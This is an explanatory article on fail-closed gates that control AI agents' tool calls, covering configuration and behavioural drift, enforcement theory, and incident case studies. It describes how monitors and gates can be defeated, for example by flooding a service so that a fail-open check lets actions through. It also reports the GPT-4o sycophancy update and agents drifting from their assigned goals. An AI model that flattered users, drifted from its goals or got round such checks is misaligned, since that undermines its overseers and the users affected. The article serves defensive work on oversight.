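# Fail-closed enforcement for AI agents: halting on policy mismatch or drift

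## What does it mean for an AI agent to fail closed?

Fail-closed enforcement controls an AI agent by treating doubt as a reason to stop. It blocks the agent's next action if that action breaks a rule, if someone has changed the agent since its approval, or if the check that should decide cannot give an answer. In some designs, the whole agent stops until a person restarts it. Engineers already used the term for locks and valves, and it now appears in work on AI because companies let language models act on other systems as well as write text.

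### Agents, tool calls, policies and gates

NIST, the US standards agency, describes AI agents as software systems that perform tasks autonomously. Most current agents have a large language model at their core, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model alone only produces text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, lists what developers add to turn the model into an agent: external tools, outside data sources, memory and a way of planning. The agent also has privileges, meaning permissions to act on other systems, and is designed to work without a person watching every step.

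A small company might use an AI agent that can read its mailbox, send email and make payments from its account. When a supplier emails an invoice for €800, the agent works out that the company owes the money and produces a short structured message specifying the payment tool, the account to pay, the amount and a reference. This message is a tool call, a single request by the agent to act outside the model. No money moves until a separate program carries out the request, so the request can be checked first.

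A policy is a set of rules that define which actions the agent may take and under what conditions. The company might require the finance manager's confirmation for payments above €5,000 and forbid the assistant from paying any supplier whose invoices are in dispute. A person or program then has to translate these requirements into rules that software can evaluate. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a compiler that does this and sorts the rules into two types. A "forbidden" rule blocks a tool call while a condition holds, such as an open dispute, and a "precondition" rule blocks the call until a condition holds, such as the manager's confirmation.

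The gate is the component that receives each proposed tool call before it runs and allows or blocks it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a function of three inputs:

g(tool name, arguments, current state) → {allow, reject}

In the example, the tool name is the payment tool, the arguments are the account and the €800, and the current state includes the list of open disputes. This kind of gate is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer, and no language model takes part in the decision. If the gate allows the call, it runs unchanged. If the gate rejects it, the payment tool never receives the request, and the agent gets a message with the reason. In other designs, a language model helps write the rules. *Sapien* (2026), for example, describes a system in which a model writes a new policy for each task before the agent starts work, and an enforcer then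 checks every call against that policy.

### Closed, open and safe

A gate can fail like any other software. Suppose the register of disputes is offline when the assistant tries to pay the €800, so the gate cannot determine whether the policy permits the payment. The gate fails closed if it blocks the call and fails open if it lets the call through. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in the US non-profit's catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as falling back, after an error, to a state less secure than the other options. One of its examples is a system that reverts to its most permissive access rules.

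Current agent designs include both behaviours. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a gate fails open: if an error occurs inside it, the surrounding software records the error and runs the original call. The stated purpose is to keep faults in the gates from blocking permitted actions. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a control layer for robots that fails closed, halting all actions by default if it crashes or stops responding.

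It is tempting to read "closed" as "safe", but an electric door lock shows that the two can come apart. In a fail-secure lock, electric current releases the door, so a power cut leaves it locked. In a fail-safe lock, current holds the door shut, so a power cut releases it. During a fire, the locked door protects the goods in the room and may trap the people. The released door lets the people out, and it also lets a thief in. (Many fail-secure locks keep a handle on the inside that works without power.)

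NIST makes the same distinction. It uses *fail secure* for a shutdown that preserves the system's secure state, although the failure might still damage something, and *fail safe* for one that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, although the failure might still compromise security. Failing closed is closest to failing secure. When the gate blocks the €800 payment, the money stays in the account, which is the secure result. It is also the safe result if the bill is for stationery, because paying late harms nobody, but missing an insurance premium could leave the company without cover overnight. Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a system can remain stopped without causing harm, and some agents don't always have one available.

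A system can also keep running with fewer functions. TechTarget's *graceful degradation* defines the term as the ability to keep limited functionality even after a large part of the system is lost. NIST's similar term, *fail soft*, describes a system that shuts down affected functions if they are non-essential and keeps the rest. If the dispute register is offline, the assistant could stop making payments but continue to answer email. The payment function has then failed closed while the assistant as a whole has degraded gracefully, so it helps to ask which part of a system a label describes.

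### The principle of fail-safe defaults

The idea has a long history in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for systems that control who may use stored information. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", says that a system should refuse access by default and grant it only under conditions the designer has listed. The paper credits this principle to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965.

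Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a guarded door. The guard demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor has. A gate on an agent's tool calls has the same role as the guard. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires the guard to check every access to every object, because he offers little protection if there is another way in.

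They favor this default because a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to produce a refusal, which somebody soon notices. If the mechanism lists exclusions instead, a mistake tends to let a request through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

The two rule types in *NOMOS* reproduce this difference. Suppose the gate has no information about disputes. A forbidden rule ("block if there is a dispute") silently lets the payment through, while a precondition rule ("block until the register shows the supplier is clear") holds it back. For this reason, the *NOMOS* compiler favors preconditions when it translates sentences about confirmation or authorization.

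Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 term "fail-safe default" can mislead a modern reader. They called refusal safe because they were concerned with protecting information, but a door lock that stays shut when it fails is called "fail-secure".

### Four events that can trigger a stop

A fail-closed design must define which events trigger a stop. The possible events are a check that cannot run, a configuration that does not match its approved version, a proposed action that breaks a rule, and behaviour that has drifted.

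A check cannot run when the gate has crashed, a service it relies on does not answer, or information it needs is missing, so nobody has established whether the action is allowed. Some authors reserve "fail closed" for this situation. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker, a program that holds the credentials for changing cloud systems and makes approved changes on an agent's behalf. The broker records a "reject" when, for example, the request does not match what the approval covers, and "fail closed" when it cannot reach the service that tracks withdrawn approvals. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the distinction, since its text places a failed signature check under "fail closed" and its table of checks places it under "reject". In its wider sense, "fail closed" covers both stopping because a check found a problem and stopping because a check could not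 run.

A configuration mismatch concerns the agent itself. When a company approves an agent, it can record the agent's prompt (the standing instructions for the model), tools, model, settings and policy. This record is the locked specification, and any later change to the agent's definition or settings is configuration drift. Suppose an employee adds one line to the assistant's prompt: "treat invoices from this supplier as already confirmed". *KYA* (2026), which describes a system for tracking agents, points out that a one-line edit like this changes the agent's policy but leaves no trace in tools that only monitor behaviour.

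Programs usually detect such an edit by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed mathematical procedure computes from a longer piece of data. The same text always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives, for all practical purposes, a different one, so a program can compare two short strings instead of two long documents. If the strings differ, something has changed, but the hash alone does not show what changed or whether it matters. A hash of the policy or configuration is called a policy hash. The system in *KYA* hashes 18 fields, including the prompt, tools, model and access level, and reports which parts differ. It then asks an operator to review the change, so a mismatch raises an alarm but does not necessarily stop anything. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes going further by regularly querying the model's provider with software that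 can trigger a change in the agent's official status, without waiting for a person, when it finds a new version of the underlying model.

When a proposed action breaks a rule, the check has worked as intended and the gate refuses the action. This happens, for example, if the assistant tries to pay €9,000 without the manager's confirmation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ToolFence that checks not only the amount and the recipient but also where a sensitive value came from. A gate of this kind could accept an account number from the company's own supplier list and refuse the same number if it came from an incoming email. The survey also covers systems that check sequences of calls. A company might allow the assistant to read the payroll file and to email a customer, but forbid it from doing the two in a row.

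Behavioural drift is a change over time in what the agent does, and it can occur even when no single action breaks a rule and every hash still matches. For example, the assistant might have routinely asked for confirmation of unusual invoices but almost stopped doing so over two months. The provider may have changed the model without changing its name, or the incoming invoices may be different. *KYA* includes a signal that can detect such a case by comparing the level of human oversight declared in the configuration with the level people actually exercise. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) compares how often an agent uses each of its tools with an earlier pattern of use. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistic for how far one probability distribution departs from another. Unlike a hash mismatch, drift is a matter of degree, so somebody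 has to choose the threshold at which it counts.

"Drift" can also mean a change in the system on which the agent acts, which is how He and Yu use it. In their example, an agent gets approval to open a port in a firewall, but the part of the network behind the firewall goes out of service before the agent proceeds. The agent's configuration and behaviour have not changed, but the approval no longer matches the state of the network.

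### Blocking an action, halting a run, suspending an agent

None of these events determines how much should stop. Suppose the assistant is processing forty invoices and something goes wrong at the fourteenth.

The smallest response is to block one action. The gate refuses the fourteenth payment and the assistant moves on to the fifteenth. In *Sapien*, the agent receives the refusal and can correct its plan and try something else. *NOMOS* returns an error that names the rule and quotes the policy sentence behind it. He and Yu's broker can also have the agent resubmit a proposal for approval, for instance when the policy has changed since the original approval.

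Halting the run ends the whole task. Thirteen payments have gone out, the other twenty-seven remain unsent, and the assistant does nothing more with that batch. The company can still give it a new task on Monday.

A suspended agent cannot start any run until someone with the authority to do so reinstates it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) gives a formal rule for when a halt should be referred to such a person. The system keeps an estimate of drift, D(t), and compares it with a threshold θ over a window of length ΔT. If the estimate reaches the threshold but falls back below it within the window, the halt is transient and an automatic recovery process takes over. If D(t) ≥ θ throughout the window, the halt is persistent, and the decision passes from the software that runs the agent to a person with that authority. Under the paper's rules, that software must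 not alter its own baseline while running, because it could then clear a halt by redefining what counts as normal.

Each response can also be wrong. A false block refuses a single action that the policy permits, such as a €300 payment to a supplier in good standing. A false halt stops a run, or a whole agent, that had done nothing wrong. The opposite error is a miss, in which a real violation or a harmful change gets past the check. Qin and colleagues use "over-blocking" for refusing legitimate actions and "under-blocking" for letting unsafe ones go ahead. A miss is harder to notice than a false halt, because the assistant carries on as before instead of leaving twenty-seven unpaid invoices for somebody to ask about.

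## What happens when a change goes unnoticed?

Since April 2025, three AI developers have published accounts of changes that made their products worse and reached users before anyone stopped them. Some lasted a few hours and others more than a month. Several of the products were chatbots, but agents run on the same kinds of models.

### Three changes to a coding agent

Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files. Anthropic makes both the agent and the Claude models it runs on. In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made.

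On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. High effort sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen, and internal tests showed only slightly worse results at medium. A message inside the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

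On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session after an hour's break. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The agent kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and they released a fix on 10 April.

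The third change, made on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt to make a wordy new model briefer. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and two models scored 3% lower on one of them. The company removed the line on 20 April.

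Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff were also using different builds of the product from the public. An outsider, Stella Laurenzo, had more success by analyzing 6,852 session files from actual use, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude Code had moved from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match closely. At least part of what looked like behavioural drift from the outside probably came from an altered setting and a bug.

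### Faults in the servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs in the systems that run its models. These bugs meant that customers could get worse answers even if they kept the same model, prompt and settings.

On 5 August 2025, a bug in Anthropic's software began sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The fix came on 4 September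 and reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September, six weeks after the bug appeared.

Two more bugs appeared in late August. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, until engineers reversed it on 2 September. The other affected how the model chose its next word. The model gives each possible word a probability, and a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results. An older workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

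Users started reporting poor answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from ordinary feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations with poor answers.

### A different model under the same name

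On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a retrained version that had the same name. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) links this behaviour to safety concerns such as mental health and emotional over-reliance.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra score in training. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this score probably rewarded agreement and weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

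OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery. The company released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, a process that took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

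A change in a model can also build up over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI has that figure because a safety researcher asked to include the word in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits. The habit was harmless, and it was still present in early testing of GPT-5.5. OpenAI contrasts it with the usual kind of bug, which causes a sudden drop in a test score and can be traced to a specific change.

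### An edit that bypassed review

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed its system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them. Users and reporters could see the problem immediately, but xAI did not answer reporters' questions for more than a day.

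xAI then blamed an "unauthorized modification". Somebody had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. The company has since published Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can compare versions, although they cannot confirm from a public file that the running chatbot uses the same text.

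### Goal drift in real models

In all these cases, somebody had changed the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. An agent's behaviour might also shift during a long run without any such change, because the model rereads a growing history of its own messages and actions. Researchers call one form of this *goal drift*, in which the agent moves away from its original goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The shares on offer forced a choice between the two. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed the agent towards the other goal, without ever instructing it to switch. The researchers scored drift as

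drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the fraction of the available budget that the agent put into the right shares in a baseline run without pressure, and φ_e is the same fraction under pressure. If the fraction falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. If it rises, the score is zero.

Each experiment used 20 runs. When the prompt only stated the goal, the models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only that goal significantly reduced the drift in every case.

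In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps (one trading quarter each). Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 steps. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

To look for a cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long, meaningless message, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of replies. They concluded that models tend to copy patterns in their own history, but called this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

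Newer models do much better on the original task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated it with a more explicit prompt and 10 runs per experiment, on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed on its goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations.

The researchers then let each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Over the next 10 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to it consistently. If a company passes a half-finished job from a cheap model to a better one, the better model may therefore drift too. The effect was much weaker in a second simulation, in which the agent put emergency room patients in order, so it depends heavily on the task.

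In another experiment, the researchers had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An agent can therefore have the approved prompt and still follow an earlier one. If a company discovers an unauthorized edit mid-run, restoring the prompt may not be enough, and it may be safer to start again without the old history.

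### A simulation of 847 workflows

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger figures for drift, based on modelled teams of AI agents doing business tasks. Rath scored each team's stability from 0 to 1, combining 12 measures such as the consistency of its answers and its choice of tools. In half of the cases that drifted, the score fell below 0.85 within 73 interactions. Teams that had drifted badly completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable teams.

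Rath simulated all 847 workflows behind these figures instead of running real agents. He modelled the agents' behaviour on GPT-4 and two Claude models and also generated the labels for correct answers, so the speed of the decline depends on what he assumed about it. The 42% is a comparison of the worst teams with the best, not the average loss across all workflows. Rath also reports that people had to intervene about three times as often in teams with low stability scores, but this result is partly circular because frequent intervention itself lowers the score.

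Rath simulated the workflows he studied, but his list of limitations refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation windows of up to 18 months, as if he had monitored working systems. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* mentions the simulation but still labels his results "observed data", and uses them to support its claim that an unsupervised agent crosses a safety limit within hundreds of operations.

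The experiments with real models are less alarming, but they cannot settle the matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models Rath imitated, kept buying the right shares in runs of up to 74 steps, but it was working alone on a narrow task. Rath's figures concern teams of agents working over months, and none of the work discussed here tests them on real agents of that kind.

### What a locked specification would have revealed

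Whether a comparison would have caught these changes depends on what the approved record contains. Take a company that uses one of these products and has locked its own specification:

| Change | Would the comparison show a mismatch? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | Yes, if the record contains the value "high" and not just "default" |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Only if the record includes the exact version of the software |
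| Claude Code: word limits | Yes, if the record covers Anthropic's system prompt as well as the company's own |
| Claude: server faults of 2025 | No, because the model, prompt and settings stayed the same |
| GPT-4o: flattering update | No, if the record identifies the model only by name |
| OpenAI models: goblin metaphors | It would show each new model version, but not the habit |
| Grok: unauthorized edit | Yes, if the record includes the system prompt |
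| Goal drift during a run | No, because only the agent's history has changed |

The result also depends on who makes the comparison. Anthropic had approved all three changes to Claude Code, so a check against its own approved version would not have flagged the effort setting or the word limits. A customer's check could have caught both, but it would also have stopped the agent for every harmless update. At xAI, however, Grok's running prompt no longer matched the one the company had approved, so a fail-closed check could have stopped the chatbot before its first bad reply, provided that the person who got around the review could not also get around the check.

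A customer would have had only the agent's behaviour as evidence of the server faults or goal drift. The same is true of the GPT-4o update for anyone who knew the model only by its name.

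## Why stop instead of carrying on with reduced function?

A company that had locked its specification could have spotted the word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026. It would then have had to either halt the agent until somebody had read the new line or let it carry on, perhaps with fewer permissions. The main arguments for halting are that a company can usually correct a wrongful stop more easily than a wrongful action, and that a check that lets actions through when it breaks offers no protection against anyone who can break it.

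### Which mistakes can a company reverse?

If the gate wrongly blocks the €800 payment, the finance manager can review and release it the next morning, but if it wrongly allows a payment to a fraudster, the money may be gone before anybody looks. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* calls over-restriction "costly but reversible" because a person can review a blocked action and revise the decision, and under-restriction "cheap but irreversible" because nobody can recall leaked data or settled fraud. On this view the difference is structural, so a designer should not trade one error off against the other.

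RiskGate, the system the paper describes, builds in this asymmetry. Its automatic controller can tighten the limits on an agent, leave them alone or stop the agent, but it can never loosen them. Otherwise, an attacker who learned how to trigger a loosening could widen the limits. The paper describes the same risk with emergency overrides, since someone with stolen credentials could weaken the defences while they still appeared to be on. The drawback of never loosening limits is that the controller cannot correct itself when it has been too cautious. A person or a slower process that learns from past decisions has to do that.

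The argument that blocking is the reversible choice holds for payments and leaks, but not for every action. A bid held until morning is worthless if the auction closed at midnight, and a company can restore a wrongly edited file from a backup.

RiskGate's own settings also sit oddly with the argument. One component learns where to set the alarm threshold from a system of points: 1.5 for a correct block, 0.5 for correctly allowing an action, −1 for a missed anomaly and −2 for a needless block. The needless block therefore carries the heaviest penalty. One passage of the paper attributes this to operational costs, while another cites the same numbers as a reflection of how much more missed fraud costs than blocked legitimate payments. If the points governed a single decision, with p as the probability of an anomaly, blocking would score higher when

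1.5p − 2(1 − p) > −p + 0.5(1 − p)

This condition simplifies to p > 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad. The paper reports no measurements of RiskGate in use, so the asymmetry is supported only by a design argument.

### What can an attacker do with a broken check?

A gate that fails open stops protecting the company whenever it can't run its checks. Suppose the register of disputed invoices is offline 1% of the time. If the outages are random, the gate lets through about 1% of the payments it should block, and a company might accept that. But somebody who wants a disputed invoice paid has a reason to cause an outage, for example by flooding the register with requests just before the invoice arrives. The gate may stop none of that person's payments, even if random outages are rare.

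A fault can have a similar effect without an attacker. If badly formatted invoices crash the gate, it fails on the invoices that most need checking. By Saltzer and Schroeder's argument, the failure may go unnoticed because the payments go out as usual.

Failing closed does not remove the weakness, however, because the person who floods the register can now prevent the company from paying anyone. The choice therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For payments, most companies would probably choose the delay. For an assistant that only sorts incoming mail, a gate that fails closed could let a vandal stop the work, while a gate that fails open would let through little of consequence. The fail-open design in *Reason Less, Verify More* makes sense where faults are accidental and violations are easy to repair.

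### When is a stop worth its cost?

A simple rule puts these costs together. Suppose the agent no longer matches its locked specification and is about to act. Let p be the probability that the mismatch is harmful, L the loss if the agent proceeds and the mismatch is harmful, and C the cost of a halt that turns out to be needless. Proceeding has an expected loss of pL, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The company should stop when

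pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

The table applies the rule to a large payment and to a low-stakes read, such as looking up a supplier's opening hours. A needless halt costs €200 in both cases, mostly for somebody's time.

| | Payment | Harmless read |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless halt (C) | €200 | €200 |
| Loss if the mismatch is harmful (L) | €50,000 | €100 |
| Stop if p is above | 0.4% | 67% |
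| Expected loss from proceeding if p = 1% | €500 | €1 |
| Expected cost of stopping if p = 1% | €198 | €198 |

With a 1% chance of harm, the company should block the payment and allow the read. The same mismatch therefore justifies stopping one action but not the other, and applying the rule to each tool call leaves the agent working with reduced function.

The probability of harm, p, is hard to estimate from a changed hash alone. This hardly matters for the payment, because the decision is the same whether p is 1% or 20%. For actions with intermediate stakes, the decision depends on the estimate. If L were €2,000, the threshold would be about 9%, and a company that could not tell 5% from 15% would not know whether to stop. It could count how many past mismatches were harmful, but that record would be little help in estimating the risk from a new kind of attack.

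A high cost of stopping also strengthens the case for carrying on. For the company's insurance premium, C might be €20,000, which would raise the threshold for a €50,000 loss from 0.4% to about 29%.

The rule can also justify halting a whole run. If somebody has tampered with the agent's prompt, all forty invoices in a batch may be affected, and a single €200 review could determine whether they are. The possible loss is then €2 million, so the threshold for stopping drops to 0.01%. If the agent is about to repeat the harmless read a thousand times, the possible loss is €100,000, and the company should stop at any probability above 0.2%, provided that one review is enough for all the reads.

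Reduced function also depends on a working gate. An agent that reads the payroll file does little damage as long as something reliable prevents it from emailing the contents. If the mismatch is in the gate's own policy, reduced function would rely on a gate the company has reason to doubt, so a full halt is easier to defend.

The rule assumes that a justified stop prevents the entire loss and costs nothing, although somebody still has to finish the work. It also compares averages, so a company that could not survive a €50,000 loss should stop sooner than the formula suggests.

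### What can a gate guarantee?

A company may want to know that its agent will never do a certain thing, not just that it usually behaves well. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can guarantee if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program when the next step would break the policy. Such monitors include firewalls, most access controls in operating systems, and a gate that halts an agent's run.

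Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. Any run that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair the violation. For example, "never send an email after reading the payroll file" is a safety property. The limit exists because the monitor has access only to the steps taken so far and the one about to happen. It cannot allow a violation on the chance that the program will make up for it later, since the program might stop before it does.

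Schneider describes how to enforce such a policy with a *security automaton*, a machine that changes state as the program acts. The payroll rule needs two states. The automaton starts in "file not read", where it permits every step, and moves to "file read" when the agent opens the file. In that second state it has no move for sending an email, so it ends the run if the agent tries to send one.

This guarantee holds only if the agent cannot alter the automaton and the automaton recognizes every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be hidden deep inside the program. An agent with a web browser, for instance, could send the salaries by typing them into an online form.

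A monitor cannot enforce some policies exactly, because no single run can show whether the program obeyed them. Suppose a company wants nothing in the payroll file to influence what its agent writes to suppliers. Checking this would require knowing what the agent would have written if the file had been different. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the agent opens the file, and this will block many harmless messages.

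A stricter rule never breaks a safety property, because forbidding more runs cannot make a bad thing happen. Schneider points out that even a monitor that forbids everything satisfies the policy. A proof that a gate never permits a violation is therefore no evidence that the agent can still do its job.

Schneider concedes that terminating the program "might seem draconian" and considers notifying the program of the problem so that it can try another step. A monitor that may either notify or terminate can enforce the same policies as one that only terminates, but a monitor that must always let the program continue can enforce fewer. In his example, the policy requires that a user get access to a resource within a fixed number of program steps. Once the steps have run out, any further step breaks the policy, so the monitor can enforce it only by stopping the program. The user still does not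 get the resource, and Schneider leaves open how much such cases matter in practice.

### The enforceability theorem for agents

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) adapts this theory to gates that decide on an agent's tool calls before they take effect. Ray requires a gate to be *sound*, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. The gate must also be *transparent*, meaning that it changes nothing if all the agent's proposals comply. This second requirement rules out the monitor that forbids everything.

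For policies that permit at least one course of action, Ray's Theorem 1 states that a gate can meet both requirements if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can work out from its records whether the next action would break the policy. The records can include stored values and running totals. For example, to enforce a daily cap of €5,000 per supplier, the gate keeps a total for each supplier and day. If a supplier has received €4,600 today, the gate would allow a payment of €300 but block one of €800.

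The theorem assumes that every check the gate relies on gives the correct answer. This is reasonable for a spending cap, but less so for Ray's contrasting example, a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Enforcing that rule requires judging whether a text contains personal information, and a language model will sometimes judge wrongly. A gate that relies on one can offer at most a statistical guarantee, and letting fewer violations through generally means blocking more permitted emails.

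The company also needs to know that its rules can block something, because a rule that never applies gives false comfort. Ray proves that no program can determine this for every set of rules if the rule language includes two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A program can always determine it for simpler languages that cover spending caps and revoked access.

The gate can enforce every policy in the class by blocking each offending action and letting the agent continue, so the theorem does not require it to end the run. Ray also considers gates that replace a refused action with another, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. This does not let the gate enforce more policies, but it can reduce the harm from mistakes. If saving a draft harms the company a fifth as much as blocking the email, the harm from false blocks falls to a fifth or less, provided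 that saving a draft is always within the policy. As long as the gate and its policy are intact, an agent can often carry on with reduced function without weakening the guarantee.

### Why can't a gate ensure that a confirmation follows every payment?

Suppose the company wants a confirmation to follow every payment eventually. Ray's Proposition 1 shows that no gate of this kind can enforce that policy. The gate must decide as soon as the agent proposes a payment. A transparent gate has to let the payment through, because the run would comply with the policy if the agent later obtained a confirmation. But the agent might do nothing more after the payment is made, leaving the policy violated and the gate with no further action to block.

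The policy is not a safety property, because a violation never becomes final. However long the company has waited, the confirmation might still come.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied a more powerful kind of monitor in *Edit automata*. According to their 2003 technical report, an edit automaton can terminate a program, suppress single actions without ending the run, and insert actions of its own. It can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Ray uses the payment rule as an example, in which the automaton holds the payment back and releases it only when the confirmation arrives.

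This solution works only if the confirmation can come before the payment. The finance manager can confirm an invoice while the money is still in the account, but a supplier cannot confirm receipt of money that has not been sent. The method does not work at all with Ray's gates, because they cannot hold an action and carry it out later.

The company can often replace the policy with a similar one that a gate can enforce. It could require the manager's confirmation before each payment, which is the kind of precondition rule *NOMOS* produces. If it needs the supplier's receipt, it could block each new payment until the receipt for the previous one arrives, so that at most one payment is outstanding.

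A deadline such as "a confirmation must arrive within 24 hours" is a safety property, because the violation becomes final when the time is up. Schneider's monitors still cannot enforce it, because they can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A gate can only observe the passage of time, so the most it can do about a missed deadline is raise an alarm or restrict what the agent does next.

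### Is doing nothing neutral?

Ray's theorem treats a blocked action as having no outside effect, so blocking never causes a violation and the gate always has a safe choice. Ray acknowledges that this is an abstraction. It ignores the delay, the agent's knowledge that it was refused, changes to its memory and any further attempts.

Halting can leave a task half done without violating the policy. In Schneider's example of a paid service, once a customer has paid, the automaton forbids the provider to do anything except deliver the service. A provider that takes the money and then stops has not violated the policy. Similarly, an agent might move money between two accounts by withdrawing it from one and depositing it in the other. If the gate halts the run between the two steps, no forbidden action has taken place, but the money is in neither account.

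For cases where a block has consequences, Ray gives an extended version of the decision rule. The gate should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Here λ is the cost assigned to a violation and w is the cost of a needless block, corresponding to L and C. The new term, Γ, is the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after letting the action through. If these are equal, Γ is zero and the rule reduces to the simple one. For the €50,000 payment with a 1% chance of harm, the left side is €500 − €198 = €302. A €400 late fee, charged whenever the gate blocks a genuine bill, adds an expected €396, which is enough to reverse the decision.

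Γ can also depend on how the agent reacts to a refusal. Ray describes two hypothetical agents that behave identically until an action is blocked. After a refusal, one continues with a permitted action, while the other may attempt a new violation, so the gate has to keep intervening. No analysis of records made without a gate could tell the two agents apart. In Ray's experiments with a real model, some attacks succeeded only when a gate was in place. To learn how an agent reacts to refusals, a company has to block its actions in a test and watch what it does next.

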